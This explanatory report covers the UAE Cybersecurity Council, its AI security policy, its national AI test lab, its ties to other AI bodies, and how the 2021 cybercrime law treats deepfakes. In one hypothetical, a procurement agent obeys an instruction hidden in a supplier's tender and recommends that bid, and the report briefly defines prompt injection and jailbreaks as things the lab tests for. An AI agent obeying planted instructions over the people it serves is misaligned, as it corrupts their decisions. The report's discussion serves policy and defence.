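# The UAE Cybersecurity Council's place in the country's AI governance and security policy

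## What is the UAE Cybersecurity Council, and what can it decide about AI?

The UAE Cybersecurity Council (also spelled "Cyber Security Council" in its own documents) is the federal body that sets the United Arab Emirates' cybersecurity policy, including minimum security requirements for adopting artificial intelligence. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the government's Head of Cybersecurity, chairs it. Other officials and bodies handle other parts of AI policy, among them a minister of state for AI and a federal AI and Data Authority, which the government announced in June 2026.

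The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, of which Abu Dhabi and Dubai are the most powerful. Each emirate has its own ruler and government, so a hospital or a bank may answer to both an emirate regulator and a federal one. At the federal level, a Cabinet approves national policies and issues resolutions. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the Prime Minister and ruler of Dubai, heads the Cabinet. A separate body, the Supreme Council for National Security, handles defence and intelligence matters.

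### Origin and reporting line

The Cabinet approved the Cybersecurity Council at a meeting on 29 November 2020 (Dubai Protocol Department, *Mohammed bin Rashid approves UAE Environment Policy, UAE Cybersecurity Council*, 2020). The UAE Government's *Cyber safety and digital security* lists the council's tasks as developing a national strategy, contributing to a legal framework on cybercrime and establishing a response plan for cyber incidents. The council first met online in January 2021, with federal and local authorities attending (Irfan, *UAE Cybersecurity Council Holds First Meeting Remotely*, 2021).

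Accounts of the council's legal power differ. The Cyber Policy Portal's *National Cyber Security Council (NCSC)*, an entry in an international database, describes its role as suggesting and drafting legislation. In an interview with Ng (2025), *How the UAE proactively protects its digital economy*, Al Kuwaiti went much further, saying the council has "legal authority over all aspects" of securing the nation's cyberspace. The council's founding tasks fit the first description better, which would mean that another body has to enact the laws it proposes.

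It is also unclear whom the Cybersecurity Council reports to, because none of the documents cited here names one superior for all of its work. The Cabinet created it and appointed Al Kuwaiti. But he is also managing director of the National Data Centre, which is under the Supreme Council for National Security, according to *H.E. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti*, a biography from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The Cybersecurity Council submits its recommendations on encryption to the National Security Advisor for approval, according to Aletihad's *UAE approves National Encryption Policy, issues executive regulation* (2025). It probably needs the Advisor's approval at least for sensitive technical rules. It is also linked to the Presidential Court, whose chairman, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, visited the Cybersecurity Council's headquarters to review progress on the national strategy, as Al Jundi's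 *Mansour bin Zayed reviews UAE Cybersecurity Council initiatives* describes.

Government agencies have a more explicit legal duty to a committee that Al Kuwaiti chairs as Head of Cybersecurity. The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (13) of 2023* (2023) set up the Cyber Threats and Malicious Software Committee under the Minister of the Presidential Court, funded from the court's budget. Nine agencies have seats, including the Supreme Council for National Security, the Ministry of Defence, the federal prosecution and the Signals Intelligence Agency. The AI minister's office does not, though the Minister of the Presidential Court may add members. Under Article 6, any federal or local government agency that faces a cyber threat or malicious software must notify the committee as soon as possible and cooperate in carrying out its directives. The committee can therefore instruct public bodies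 during an incident, but not private companies, and the resolution sets no penalty for failing to report.

### From federal policy to emirates and sectors

Outside emergencies the Cybersecurity Council works largely through other regulators. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *National Cyber Security Governance Framework* (2026) describes how:

1. The Cybersecurity Council writes the national strategies, policies and frameworks.
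2. Each emirate's executive council appoints an Emirate Lead, who aligns local strategy with the national one, oversees the emirate's programme for protecting critical infrastructure and connects local monitoring to the National Security Operations Centre.
3. Sector Leads, to whom the Cybersecurity Council delegates authority, regulate particular critical sectors, enforce the standards for each and handle resilience and incident response.

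The Cybersecurity Council can choose who supervises a critical sector, but it does not choose each emirate's representative. The framework's official summary includes no penalty for an emirate that falls behind.

Individual emirates also make their own rules. Dubai's Electronic Security Centre launched an AI security policy in September 2024, Aletihad reported. Sharjah's executive council approved the emirate's first dedicated cybersecurity strategy, which covers 2026 to 2031 and follows the national direction, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Sharjah launches Cyber Security Strategy 2026–2031 to strengthen digital resilience*.

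Responsibilities also overlap at the federal level. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Policy* sets baseline requirements for critical operators and provides for enforcement mechanisms. According to the UAE Government, the federal telecommunications regulator has its own Information Assurance Regulation and designates the critical entities that must apply it.

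The Cabinet had endorsed the National Cyber Security Strategy 2025–2031 by February 2025, according to Aletihad's *WGS 2025* (2025), and the Cybersecurity Council published it that September, according to SearchInform's *National Cyber Security Strategy for the UAE was published* (2025). The strategy has five pillars: governance, protection, innovation, "establishing and building" (of national capabilities) and partnership. According to Rahman and Subramoney's *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the governance pillar aims to remove overlaps among federal, sector and emirate bodies, and the innovation pillar covers the rapid adoption of AI and the security and privacy risks that come with it.

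Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, also describes an accreditation programme that will begin during 2026 to restrict the use of unaccredited cybersecurity providers in critical infrastructure. It calls the overall change a shift from "voluntary compliance" to "mandatory resilience". Two employees of the consultancy Ankura wrote the relevant chapter, and consultants who advise on compliance have some interest in forecasting such a shift. The accreditation requirement applies to suppliers of security services and would not by itself oblige anyone to certify an AI system.

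### The AI security policy

The National Artificial Intelligence Security Policy sets the minimum requirements that the Cybersecurity Council expects anyone adopting AI in the UAE to meet. The council's official summary groups these requirements into six parts. The table gives one requirement from each part and applies it to an invented case in which a hospital is buying an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) to read referral letters and book appointments.

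| Part of the policy | One requirement | What it could mean for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Manage supply-chain risks | Find out whose model the vendor's agent runs on and who can change it |
| Infrastructure and applications | Keep an accurate inventory of AI assets | Record the agent, its version and every hospital system it can reach |
| Algorithms | Control access to training data | Limit who can see or alter the records that the vendor uses to adapt the model |
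| Operational safety | Ensure human oversight of critical decisions | Have a nurse confirm before the agent delays an urgent referral |
| Adversarial attacks | Anticipate attacks and test defences | Hide a false instruction in a test letter and see whether the agent follows it |
| Monitoring and response | Develop a digital forensics framework for AI breaches | Keep logs from which investigators can reconstruct the agent's actions |

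This is a fairly broad idea of security that covers human oversight and reliability as well as patches and passwords. But although the Cybersecurity Council lists "ethicality" among the things the policy should safeguard, none of the six parts, as summarised, includes a requirement on bias or unequal treatment.

The policy aims to improve the security of "organisations and individuals within the UAE using artificial intelligence", which covers nearly everyone, but the official summary does not list who must comply. It also gives no adoption date and no penalty for a breach.

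The Cybersecurity Council seems most likely to have adopted its AI policy between July 2024 and May 2026. In July 2024 Al Kuwaiti named three policies in preparation, on cloud computing and data, the internet of things and security operations centres, according to Aletihad's *UAE to issue 3 new policies to boost cybersecurity* (2024). None of them was on AI. By May 2026 the Council was describing AI as a subject of its existing policies. However, an AI policy completed before July 2024 would also have been missing from the list.

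The most direct evidence on the legal force of the Cybersecurity Council's policies comes from the Financial Services Regulatory Authority (FSRA), the separate regulator for Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), a financial free zone. In an October 2025 notice, *Updates to the National Cyber Security Policies*, the FSRA told firms about new and updated Council policies and added that adherence "is not mandatory". The policies it named covered incident response, information sharing, security operations centres and cloud security, not AI. A free zone is also a special case, and a ministry or a power company may well be in a different position.

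The ADGM FSRA's own rulebook requires firms in the zone to have an incident response plan from 31 January 2026. In the same notice, the regulator recommends the Cybersecurity Council's national plan as a guide for writing it. If the AI security policy works in the same way, its force in each sector will depend on that sector's regulator.

The National Encryption Policy is somewhat firmer. The government issued an executive regulation when it announced the policy's approval in November 2025. The regulation calls on government entities to prepare officially approved plans for moving to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attack by a future quantum computer. Aletihad reported that the Cybersecurity Council oversees the migration. The official summary of the AI security policy mentions no executive regulation.

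### The National AI Test and Validation Lab

On 4 May 2026 the Cybersecurity Council announced the National AI Test and Validation Lab, a facility for checking AI systems against the Council's policies. The Council's partners are the American networking company Cisco and the UAE software company Open Innovation AI, working with the technology firm Emircom. The joint announcement (Open Innovation AI, 2026) describes the lab as already operational and governed by the Council.

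The lab tests models, agents and finished applications. It looks for prompt injection (text that tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions), jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safety limits) and leaks of private data. It also checks that nobody has tampered with a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and assesses what an agent might do with the tools it can use. The standards it applies include UAE policies, ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and the AI risk framework of the US standards institute NIST. A system that passes receives a national certification mark.

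Judging by the announcement, certification is voluntary. It contains no duty to submit a system and no penalty for deploying one without the mark. It describes the lab as "open to" government and industry, and as a service for developers "seeking to demonstrate" that they meet national requirements. Al Kuwaiti said the lab gives the country a means of securing "every AI model and every AI agent" in use in its economy, which would be hard to achieve with volunteers alone. Digital Watch's *UAE launches national AI security lab for certification and cyber resilience* reports that evaluation will take place before deployment, but this does not make it a condition of sale.

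The mark's value will depend partly on how many agents the lab tests and how independent it is. The lab aims to analyse tens of thousands of agents a year, and Open Innovation AI's chief executive expects as many as hundreds of thousands. Even 100,000 a year would be about 270 a day, so most of the testing will have to be automated. The announcement describes the lab's assessments as independent, but Cisco and Open Innovation AI supply the testing software. Open Innovation AI has also launched a "sovereign AI platform" for government and critical infrastructure with the Cybersecurity Council and the telecoms company e&, Security MEA reported. Open Innovation AI therefore sells AI infrastructure while helping to assess AI systems, possibly including some that run on its own infrastructure. The announcement sets out no rule for that situation.

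### A hospital buys an AI agent

Suppose the hospital in the table is in Abu Dhabi. The security policy lists sensible precautions for it to take, and the hospital could ask the vendor to have the lab test the agent. The lab could try the false-instruction attack to see whether it makes the agent leak patient records or misuse the booking system.

Other bodies issue the AI rules that carry consequences. The Abu Dhabi Department of Health's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) Standard* (2025) applies to every licensed healthcare entity in the emirate that develops, buys or deploys AI, and it explicitly covers AI agents. A hospital must assess an agent's risks and assign an owner to each risk. If the risk remaining after safeguards is very high, the hospital may not deploy the agent. If it is high, the agent needs a conformity assessment before and after deployment, in coordination with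 the department. Computing, storage and any vendor staff who connect remotely for support must be inside the UAE. The department audits the entities it regulates and may impose sanctions for a breach.

That standard refers to Abu Dhabi's own health cybersecurity standard and does not mention the Cybersecurity Council's AI policy. It also predates the lab. The hospital could therefore buy an agent without the national mark and not break any of the rules described here. But skipping the conformity assessment for a high-risk agent could bring sanctions. The mark might still help the hospital show that it had done due diligence.

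This could change. In May 2026 the federal Cabinet approved drafting a law on AI in health that will cover licensing, accreditation and legal liability, according to the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. If that law makes the lab's certificate a condition of accreditation, the mark will become compulsory for hospitals.

If someone hacks the agent after purchase, a hospital that counts as a government agency must notify Al Kuwaiti's committee and cooperate with its directives. The 2023 resolution creates no such duty for a private hospital, though the UAE Cyber Security Council has a separate incident response framework with reporting requirements, and sector rules may add others. The Cybercrime Law of 2021 covers criminal penalties for the attacker.

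### Warnings and attack figures

Much of what the Cybersecurity Council publishes about AI is non-binding advice. Its white paper on AI and cybersecurity, issued with the security company CPX, warned that malicious AI could outpace defenders if organisations fail to adopt suitable policies, according to Intelligent CIO Middle East's *UAE Cybersecurity Council, CPX call for collaboration of government entities*. Al Kuwaiti promotes this message abroad and at conferences in the UAE, and the World Economic Forum's *'AI is a new oil'* (2025) takes its title from his words.

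The figures that often accompany these warnings need careful reading. According to Al Jundi, Al Kuwaiti has said that the UAE ranked first in the 2024 Global Cybersecurity Index. The UAE Government says the country ranked fifth in the same index, with full marks in every category.

The attack counts are even harder to interpret. In 2023 the UAE repelled more than 50,000 cyberattacks a day, according to a Cybersecurity Council figure in CXO Insight Middle East's *UAE Cybersecurity Council advances national readiness for future quantum threats*. In May 2026 a state news agency report, published by Aletihad as *UAE Cyber Security Council, CPX launch 'UAE Cyber Factory'*, put the number at more than 800,000 a day "in recent months". The second figure is about sixteen times the first, but the first counts attacks repelled and the second attacks recorded, and neither comes with a definition of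 an attack. The closest legal definition is that of "cyber threats" in the 2023 resolution, which is broad enough to include mere attempts to gain access to a system. By that measure, an automated scan that makes a thousand access attempts might count once or a thousand times, and better sensors alone could raise the total steeply.

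## How does the Cybersecurity Council relate to the AI minister, Abu Dhabi's AI council, G42 and MBZUAI?

The Cybersecurity Council has few formal ties to the other bodies that shape AI in the UAE. It is connected to them mainly through two senior sheikhs who each hold several posts, and through companies it works with. At the federal level, the AI minister heads a new AI and Data Authority, and a Ministerial Council supervises the spread of AI through government. In the emirate of Abu Dhabi, the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC) directs AI policy and investment. G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company, and MBZUAI is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

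| Body | Level | Chair or head | What it decides | Link to the Cybersecurity Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI minister | Federal | Omar Al Olama | National AI strategy, now through the Authority | No formal link documented; duties overlap on securing government AI |
| AI and Data Authority | Federal | Omar Al Olama | Standards for data and AI in federal bodies | Formal but vague: a duty to "support cybersecurity efforts" |
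| Ministerial Council | Federal | Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed | Policy recommendations to the Cabinet; supervision of federal AI projects | Shared person: Sheikh Mansour also chairs the Presidential Court, which funds Al Kuwaiti's cyber threats committee |
| AIATC | Abu Dhabi | Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed | The emirate's AI policy, research, infrastructure and investment | Shared person: Sheikh Tahnoun is also National Security Advisor, who approves the Cybersecurity Council's encryption recommendations |
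| G42 | Company | Peng Xiao, chief executive | Its own business; no public rules | No formal link established; a G42 unit supplies AI agents to federal bodies |
| MBZUAI | University | Khaldoon Al Mubarak, chair of trustees | Its own research and teaching | Not established |

### The AI minister and the national strategy

Al Olama became the world's first minister for AI in 2017. His brief grew in July 2020 to include the digital economy and remote work, and he has also been director general of the Prime Minister's Office since 2023, according to the UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*.

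The government launched the National AI Strategy 2031 in the same year it created the AI minister's post, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The strategy aims to bring AI into areas such as education, government services and community wellbeing. It also aims for AED 335 billion (around $91 billion) in additional economic growth, according to law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026).

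Al Olama also chairs the UAE Council for Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain, a federal body dating from 2018. Its task is to propose policies that make the country friendlier to AI and speed up its adoption. Much of the minister's work has therefore been promoting AI. Al Kuwaiti is responsible for protecting the systems that use it.

Al Olama and Al Kuwaiti have held parallel posts since 2020. The Dubai Media Office's *The UAE government ministers sworn in* lists Al Olama among the ministers of state and Al Kuwaiti in a separate group of government chief executives, which also included a Head of the Digital Government. Six years later the government moved its digital government work under Al Olama but did not move cybersecurity.

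### The AI and Data Authority

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announced the AI and Data Authority on 14 June 2026. It reports directly to the Cabinet, with Al Olama as chairman, and takes over the functions of three bodies:

- the AI minister's own office
- the digital government sector of the telecommunications regulator
- the UAE Data Office, which never became fully operational, according to Morgan Lewis.

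The new body leads the national AI strategy, proposes legislation, manages government data and sets standards for AI and data management. It must also ensure that federal entities comply.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority* reports that the new Authority will oversee cybersecurity. The official announcement, the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, describes a much weaker role, in which the Authority works "to support cybersecurity efforts and government information security management". The National also describes a supporting role. The Cybersecurity Council is not among the three bodies absorbed into the Authority.

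No decree setting out the Authority's powers appears to be public, so its role in security could turn out to be larger. But the Cybersecurity Council has evidently stayed separate. Al Kuwaiti was still speaking as its head at the federal government's annual meetings in November 2026 (Al Bayan, *محمد الكويتي*, 2026). He said there that every sector is connected to a national cybersecurity centre, which traces where attacks come from and what they target.

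The Authority's work will probably overlap with the Cybersecurity Council's. A ministry that adopts AI may have to follow the Authority's standards for managing it and the Council's requirements for securing it. The Authority has an explicit duty to ensure compliance across federal entities, whereas the official summary of the AI security policy includes no penalty for a breach. If the Authority wrote the Council's requirements into its own standards, they would probably have more force within the federal government than they do now. The announcement does not commit the Authority to doing this.

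Connected devices are another likely area of overlap. Morgan Lewis points out that the telecommunications regulator has been the main federal body for the internet of things, and that nobody has yet said how much of that work will move to the Authority. The Cybersecurity Council was preparing its own internet of things policy in 2024, so a manufacturer of smart meters, for example, might have to deal with all three federal bodies.

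The same could happen with data breaches. The UAE has had a personal data protection law since 2021, but the government has not issued the regulations needed to put the law's breach notification rules into practice. Morgan Lewis says the market expects the Authority to finish them. Once it does, a company that loses customer records in a hack might have to report the data loss to the Authority and the attack to a cybersecurity regulator.

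### The Ministerial Council and the move to AI agents

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid renamed the Ministerial Development Council the Ministerial Council to put AI at the centre of government work, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed chairs it. Federal entities submit policies, legislation and strategies to the council, which makes recommendations to the Cabinet for a final decision. The Dubai Media Office says the council also supervises projects that expand the use of AI in federal operations. National cybersecurity policies that need Cabinet approval would presumably pass through it.

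Its largest AI project began in April 2026, when the Cabinet announced that AI agents would take over 50% of federal sectors, services and operations within two years. Sheikh Mansour oversees the work, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, chairs the taskforce that carries it out. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court are each aiming for 75%, according to TradeArabia's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*.

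The first four agents appeared in May. According to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat* (2026), one helps procurement teams, one supports tax audits, one gives customer service staff quick access to information, and one manages IT services and helps technical teams fix faults. In June the government launched 90-day sprints in which 50 federal entities were to build their own agents, according to Middle East AI News.

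Outsiders will find it difficult to tell whether the government has reached 50%. The Dubai Media Office reported that under the Cabinet's framework, each ministry and federal entity forms a team under its own minister or head to set targets and choose the indicators of progress. One ministry could count services and another tasks. An agent that drafts a reply for a clerk to approve might count as a converted service in one ministry but not in another.

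In September the Ministerial Council reviewed a plan for FedAI, a shared technical system on which federal entities would develop, adopt and run their agents. Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026) describes it as "flexible and secure", but does not name the body that will operate it or set its security rules. A shared system could be easier to protect, because one team could fix a flaw for everyone, but an attacker who got in could also reach many ministries at once.

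### Who is responsible for securing the agents?

No official document cited here makes one body responsible for the security of the federal agents. The work seems to be divided as follows:

- **Ministries and federal entities** decide which services to convert, through the teams that their ministers or heads lead.
- **The AI minister** leads the part of the project that covers approved AI systems, guidelines for using them and secure infrastructure for AI models.
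- **The Cybersecurity Council** sets the minimum security requirements for AI and governs the test lab.
- **Al Kuwaiti's cyber threats committee** can direct government agencies once an incident is under way.

The Cybersecurity Council does not have a leading role in the project. In May, Al Gergawi set out five tracks covering training, technology and data, internal operations, strategy and governance, and public services. Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026) reported that three ministers of state and two senior Cabinet Affairs officials lead them. Al Kuwaiti leads none, and the AI minister leads the only track with an explicit security task.

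Similarly, the Cabinet did not list security officials as members of the teams inside each ministry, although a ministry could presumably add its own. The teams are to consist of the ministry's leaders in services, operations, digital transformation and AI. At the same meeting, the Cabinet reserved a place for cybersecurity officials on another body, the Council for Digital Wellbeing.

Suppose a supplier bidding for a federal contract hides an instruction in its tender documents, and the ministry's procurement agent obeys it and recommends that bid. The ministry's team chose to use the agent, and the AI minister's track may have approved the underlying system. The Cybersecurity Council's policy calls for testing against this sort of attack. If the ministry discovers the manipulation and it counts as a cyber threat, Al Kuwaiti's committee can direct the response. The committee's role is fairly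 clear, but it's much less clear who should have stopped the ministry from using an untested agent.

Ministers and directors general have an incentive to move quickly. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid said the government would assess them on their ability to adopt the change and how quickly they implement the new standards, the Dubai Media Office reported. He did not mention security among the criteria. A minister who delays an AI agent by a month to test it could therefore look worse than one who doesn't, unless the standards require the test.

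Sheikh Mansour is probably the person best placed to settle a dispute between speed and security, because he oversees the agents project and chairs the Presidential Court, which funds Al Kuwaiti's committee. In July 2026 the Ministerial Council discussed proposals to adopt advanced AI in several fields, including cybersecurity, according to Aletihad's *Chaired by Mansour bin Zayed, Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development* (2026). But those proposals were about using AI for security work, not about securing the agents that other ministries use.

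### Abu Dhabi's AI council

Abu Dhabi has its own AI policy and aims to have the world's first fully AI-native government by 2027, ahead of the federal target. Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, who is both the UAE's president and Abu Dhabi's ruler, created the AIATC in January 2024 in his role as ruler. According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, the council is responsible for developing and implementing policies and strategies for research, infrastructure and investment in AI and advanced technology in Abu Dhabi. The council has no stated power over the other six emirates.

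The AIATC began with six members and grew to nine in a February 2025 reshuffle and eleven in another that October. Neither Al Kuwaiti nor the AI minister was on any of the three membership lists. The October members include two federal ministers, Sultan Al Jaber (industry) and Mohamed Al Suwaidi (investment), so a rule against federal office-holders can't explain the two officials' absence. The National's *President Sheikh Mohamed reconstitutes Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* (2025) identifies another member, Peng Xiao, as the chief executive of G42.

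Sheikh Tahnoun, the AIATC's chairman, is its strongest link to the Cybersecurity Council. He is also the National Security Advisor, so he can influence both how Abu Dhabi invests in AI and, through the encryption recommendations, at least some of the technical rules that protect federal systems. His holding both posts doesn't give either council authority over the other.

Under the national governance framework, federal cybersecurity policy reaches Abu Dhabi through the Emirate Lead, not the AIATC, although some people may be involved in both.

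### G42, MGX and CPX

G42 helps shape Abu Dhabi's AI policy and also has a commercial interest in it. Peng Xiao has been on the AIATC since it began, and Sheikh Tahnoun was G42's chairman when the ruler appointed him to lead the AIATC. In March 2024 the AIATC announced MGX, a technology investment company with G42 and Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign investor, as founding partners, according to the UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

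Other members of the AIATC also hold posts in the companies concerned. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, its secretary general, runs Mubadala and is vice chair of MGX. Jassem Al Zaabi heads the emirate's finance department, sits on MGX's board and chairs the telecoms group e&, according to Middle East AI News' *Two new members added to Abu Dhabi AI and technology council*. These overlapping roles probably make it easier to bring money, infrastructure and policy together quickly, but some of the people who set the emirate's AI policy also lead companies that could profit from it.

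G42 also works for the federal government. Its unit Inception42, which Circuit's *Abu Dhabi's Inception42 installs AI agents across UAE government* calls "government-backed", plans to deploy agents across federal bodies as part of the 50% target. Inception42 says the agents will carry out complex tasks with limited human intervention.

That could be hard to reconcile with the Cybersecurity Council's AI security policy, which requires human oversight of critical decisions. An agent that resets passwords or sorts complaints may need little supervision. One that selects companies for a tax investigation comes closer to making a critical decision, and much will depend on who decides which decisions count as critical. Inception42's work gives the Cybersecurity Council a practical reason to deal with G42, but it isn't evidence of a contract or reporting line between them.

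The Cybersecurity Council has a closer relationship with the security company CPX. Besides their white paper on AI and the "UAE Cyber Factory", the two produced the *State of the UAE Cybersecurity Report 2025*. It found that attackers were using AI more, including for phishing and spreading misinformation at scale, as the World Economic Forum (2025) reported. CPX sells cybersecurity, so it has a commercial interest in making the threat appear serious, but the finding is plausible. These joint projects would connect the Cybersecurity Council to G42 only if G42 owned or controlled CPX, which the projects do not establish.

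### MBZUAI and the training of federal staff

MBZUAI conducts AI research and trains specialists, and its leadership overlaps heavily with the AIATC's. Al Mubarak chairs the university's board of trustees, and Al Zaabi is a trustee. The AI minister sits on its advisory board, which also connects the university to the federal government.

The university's connection to the Cybersecurity Council is much more remote. Trustee Al Zaabi's company, e&, has worked with the Cybersecurity Council on an AI platform for government and critical infrastructure, but that work is not an agreement with the university.

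The government plans to teach all 80,000 federal employees to use AI agents, with courses for leaders, technical staff, specialists, general staff and future trainers. According to the Dubai Media Office, "leading national universities" and global technology companies helped develop the programme. MBZUAI would be an obvious candidate to help with the training, but the announcement doesn't name the universities or companies, so it doesn't show whether MBZUAI is involved.

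The training matters for security because employees will be giving agents access to government data and deciding when to trust their output. Al Gergawi said the programme would give the 80,000 staff the productive capacity of 800,000, and that training would count towards promotions and performance reviews. If employees hand over that much work, each will have far more output to check. The government has not announced a role for the Cybersecurity Council in the courses.

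## How does the 2021 cybercrime law treat fabricated content, and who enforces it?

The Cybercrime Law doesn't mention AI or deepfakes, but several of its offences cover fabricated content regardless of how it was made. The broadest is Article 52, on spreading false news. Prosecutors and police do most of the enforcement, and none of the arrests or blocking orders described below came from the Cybersecurity Council.

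### The main offences

The UAE Government's *Federal Decree-Law No. (34) of 2021 On Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes* (2021) replaced a cybercrime law from 2012. The table lists the six articles most relevant to fabricated content. Its last column shows which offences Article 71 classes as crimes against state security, a label that gives the authorities extra powers.

| Article | What it punishes | Penalty | Security crime? |
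|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | Spreading false or misleading news, or reports that contradict an official announcement | At least one year in prison and a fine of at least AED 100,000 (about $27,000); both minimums double in a crisis | Yes |
| 44, last paragraph | Altering a recording or image in order to defame or insult someone | At least one year in prison, a fine of AED 250,000 to 500,000, or both | No |
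| 54 | Creating or modifying a bot in order to spread false news in the UAE | Up to two years in prison, a fine of AED 100,000 to 1 million, or both | No |
| 40 | Taking money or other property through online fraud or impersonation | At least one year in prison, a fine of AED 250,000 to 1 million, or both | No |
| 11 | Creating a fake account, website or email address in someone else's name | Prison, a fine of AED 50,000 to 200,000, or both; up to five years and AED 2 million if the name is a government body's | Only if the name is a government body's |
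| 25 | Publishing material in order to mock the state or its public figures, or to damage their reputation | Up to five years in prison and a fine of up to AED 500,000 | Yes |

Article 52 covers reposts as well as original posts and sets no maximum fine. It has no exception for a report that contradicts an official announcement but turns out to be true. Unlike Articles 25, 44 and 54, it doesn't mention intention. Courts may still require some proof of intent under general criminal law, but on the wording alone, someone who shares a fake in good faith could be as guilty as the person who made it.

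Someone who carelessly reposts false news faces at least a year in prison and a fine, but oddly, someone convicted only under Article 54, which covers bots meant to spread false news, could receive just a fine. In practice, a person whose bot has posted false news has probably broken Article 52 too. The law defines a bot as any program created or modified to run automated tasks, which is broad enough to include an AI agent. But Article 54 wouldn't cover a developer whose chatbot gets its facts wrong, because the developer didn't intend to spread false news.

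The only recorded amendment changed none of these articles. The UAE Government's *قانون اتحادي رقم (5) لسنة 2024* (2024) replaced only Article 21, on running websites for terrorist groups. HAS Law Firm's *Combating Rumors And Cybercrimes* (2024) explains that the main prison term rose to life, from a range of 10 to 25 years. Legal Wires' database entry, *Federal Decree-Law on Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes*, also lists a single amendment.

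### A newer rule on AI images

In September 2026 the National Media Authority warned people not to use AI to generate images or videos of national symbols or public figures without official approval, according to *Using AI to create images of public figures* (Ata, 2026). The warning doesn't depend on deception, so it seems to cover flattering or clearly labelled images too.

The Authority said that such images would violate the country's media content standards. Under Article 19 of the Cybercrime Law, anyone who runs a website or account and posts content that breaks those standards faces up to a year in prison, a fine of AED 30,000 to 300,000, or both. Article 19 is also on the list of security crimes, so posting an admiring AI portrait of a minister without approval could, at least in principle, be a crime against state security.

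### A fake video of a burning landmark

Suppose that during a missile attack, a man in Dubai makes and posts an AI-generated video of a famous tower on fire. A friend believes it and forwards it to a family group chat.

Under Article 52, a person who spreads false news during a crisis by posting a fabricated video faces at least two years in prison and a fine of at least AED 200,000. Someone who reshares the video in a private group could face the same penalties, since the article contains no exception for such groups. If the original poster used an account he had set up in the name of the civil defence service, he has also broken Article 11. If someone paid him to post the video, Article 55 adds a further prison term and a fine of up to AED 2 million.

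Neither case has to end in a conviction. Article 67 allows prosecutors or the court to accept a settlement for an Article 52 offence. Before the case goes to court, the man would have to pay at least AED 100,000, half the minimum fine. Afterwards he would have to pay at least AED 400,000, double the minimum. Such settlements are unusual for an offence that the law classes as a crime against state security.

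### A deepfake of a private person

If someone puts a former colleague's face into a video of a person taking a bribe, the last paragraph of Article 44 fits well, because he has altered an image in order to defame her. He doesn't have to publish the video for the paragraph to apply.

The law is less clear if he generates the whole video from a written description and uses no picture of her. Article 44 punishes someone who modifies or processes a "record, photo or scene", and he could argue that there was no original to modify. The law's definition of child pornography, by contrast, includes images that are "real, fictional or simulated".

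Article 43 would probably fill the gap once he published the video. It covers insulting someone online or making a claim about them that would expose them to punishment or contempt. The penalty is prison, a fine of AED 250,000 to 500,000, or both. A public awareness campaign still cited the same maximum fine in October 2026, according to Emirates 24|7's *UAE warns online insults and defamation can lead to fines* (2026).

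The victim can report the video to the police. Gulf News' *The UAE Government has set strict measures to curb spread of misinformation* lists Dubai Police's e-crime platform and Abu Dhabi Police's Aman service among the places to report online crimes. Getting the video taken down quickly may be harder, because the law's fast removal procedure applies only to the security crimes in Article 71, which don't include those in Articles 43 and 44. A fake of a burning tower could therefore come down by official order within hours, while the victim of a personal deepfake might have to rely on the platform or wait for prosecutors to act.

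### A cloned voice used to steal money

In the third case, a criminal copies a company director's voice, phones the accountant and asks for an urgent transfer. Article 40 covers taking money through "false impersonation" over a network or device, whether the caller used AI or imitated the voice unaided.

Preparing the fraud can also be a crime. Article 16 punishes anyone who obtains or uses a program intending to commit one of the law's offences, so it could apply to someone who had set up voice-cloning software but not yet made the call. If the accountant became suspicious and hung up, the caller would probably face half the penalty for the completed offence, under Article 57's rule on attempts.

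The law is less helpful for getting the money back. The state can confiscate the proceeds of the crime, but Article 40 doesn't require the court to order a refund, whereas Article 41 does for unlicensed fundraising. It is much better to prevent the payment. *Dubai cyber chief urges public to be vigilant over AI-powered deepfake threat* (Abigael, 2026) reports that Dubai's cyber chief has advised people to agree "safe words" with family and friends. A company could do the same with its accountants.

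### Removal orders and appeals

Under Article 62 the competent authorities can order someone to remove content without going to court first. They can act on their own initiative or at the prosecutor's request. The orders can go to:

1. the person who posted the content, who must correct or delete it
2. the platform, which must stop users from seeing it
3. the internet provider, which must block the website or account if the other orders have failed.

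The law's definition of "illegal content" includes anything that would reduce public confidence in a government body, whether or not it is false. Under Article 53, a person or company that runs a website or account and refuses to comply without an acceptable excuse faces a fine of AED 300,000 to 1 million.

Someone who objects to an order has three working days to complain to the competent authorities. The authorities have a week to reply, and if they don't, the complaint counts as rejected. The person then has another week to appeal to a federal court in Abu Dhabi, which must decide within seven days. The court hears the appeal in private and its decision is final.

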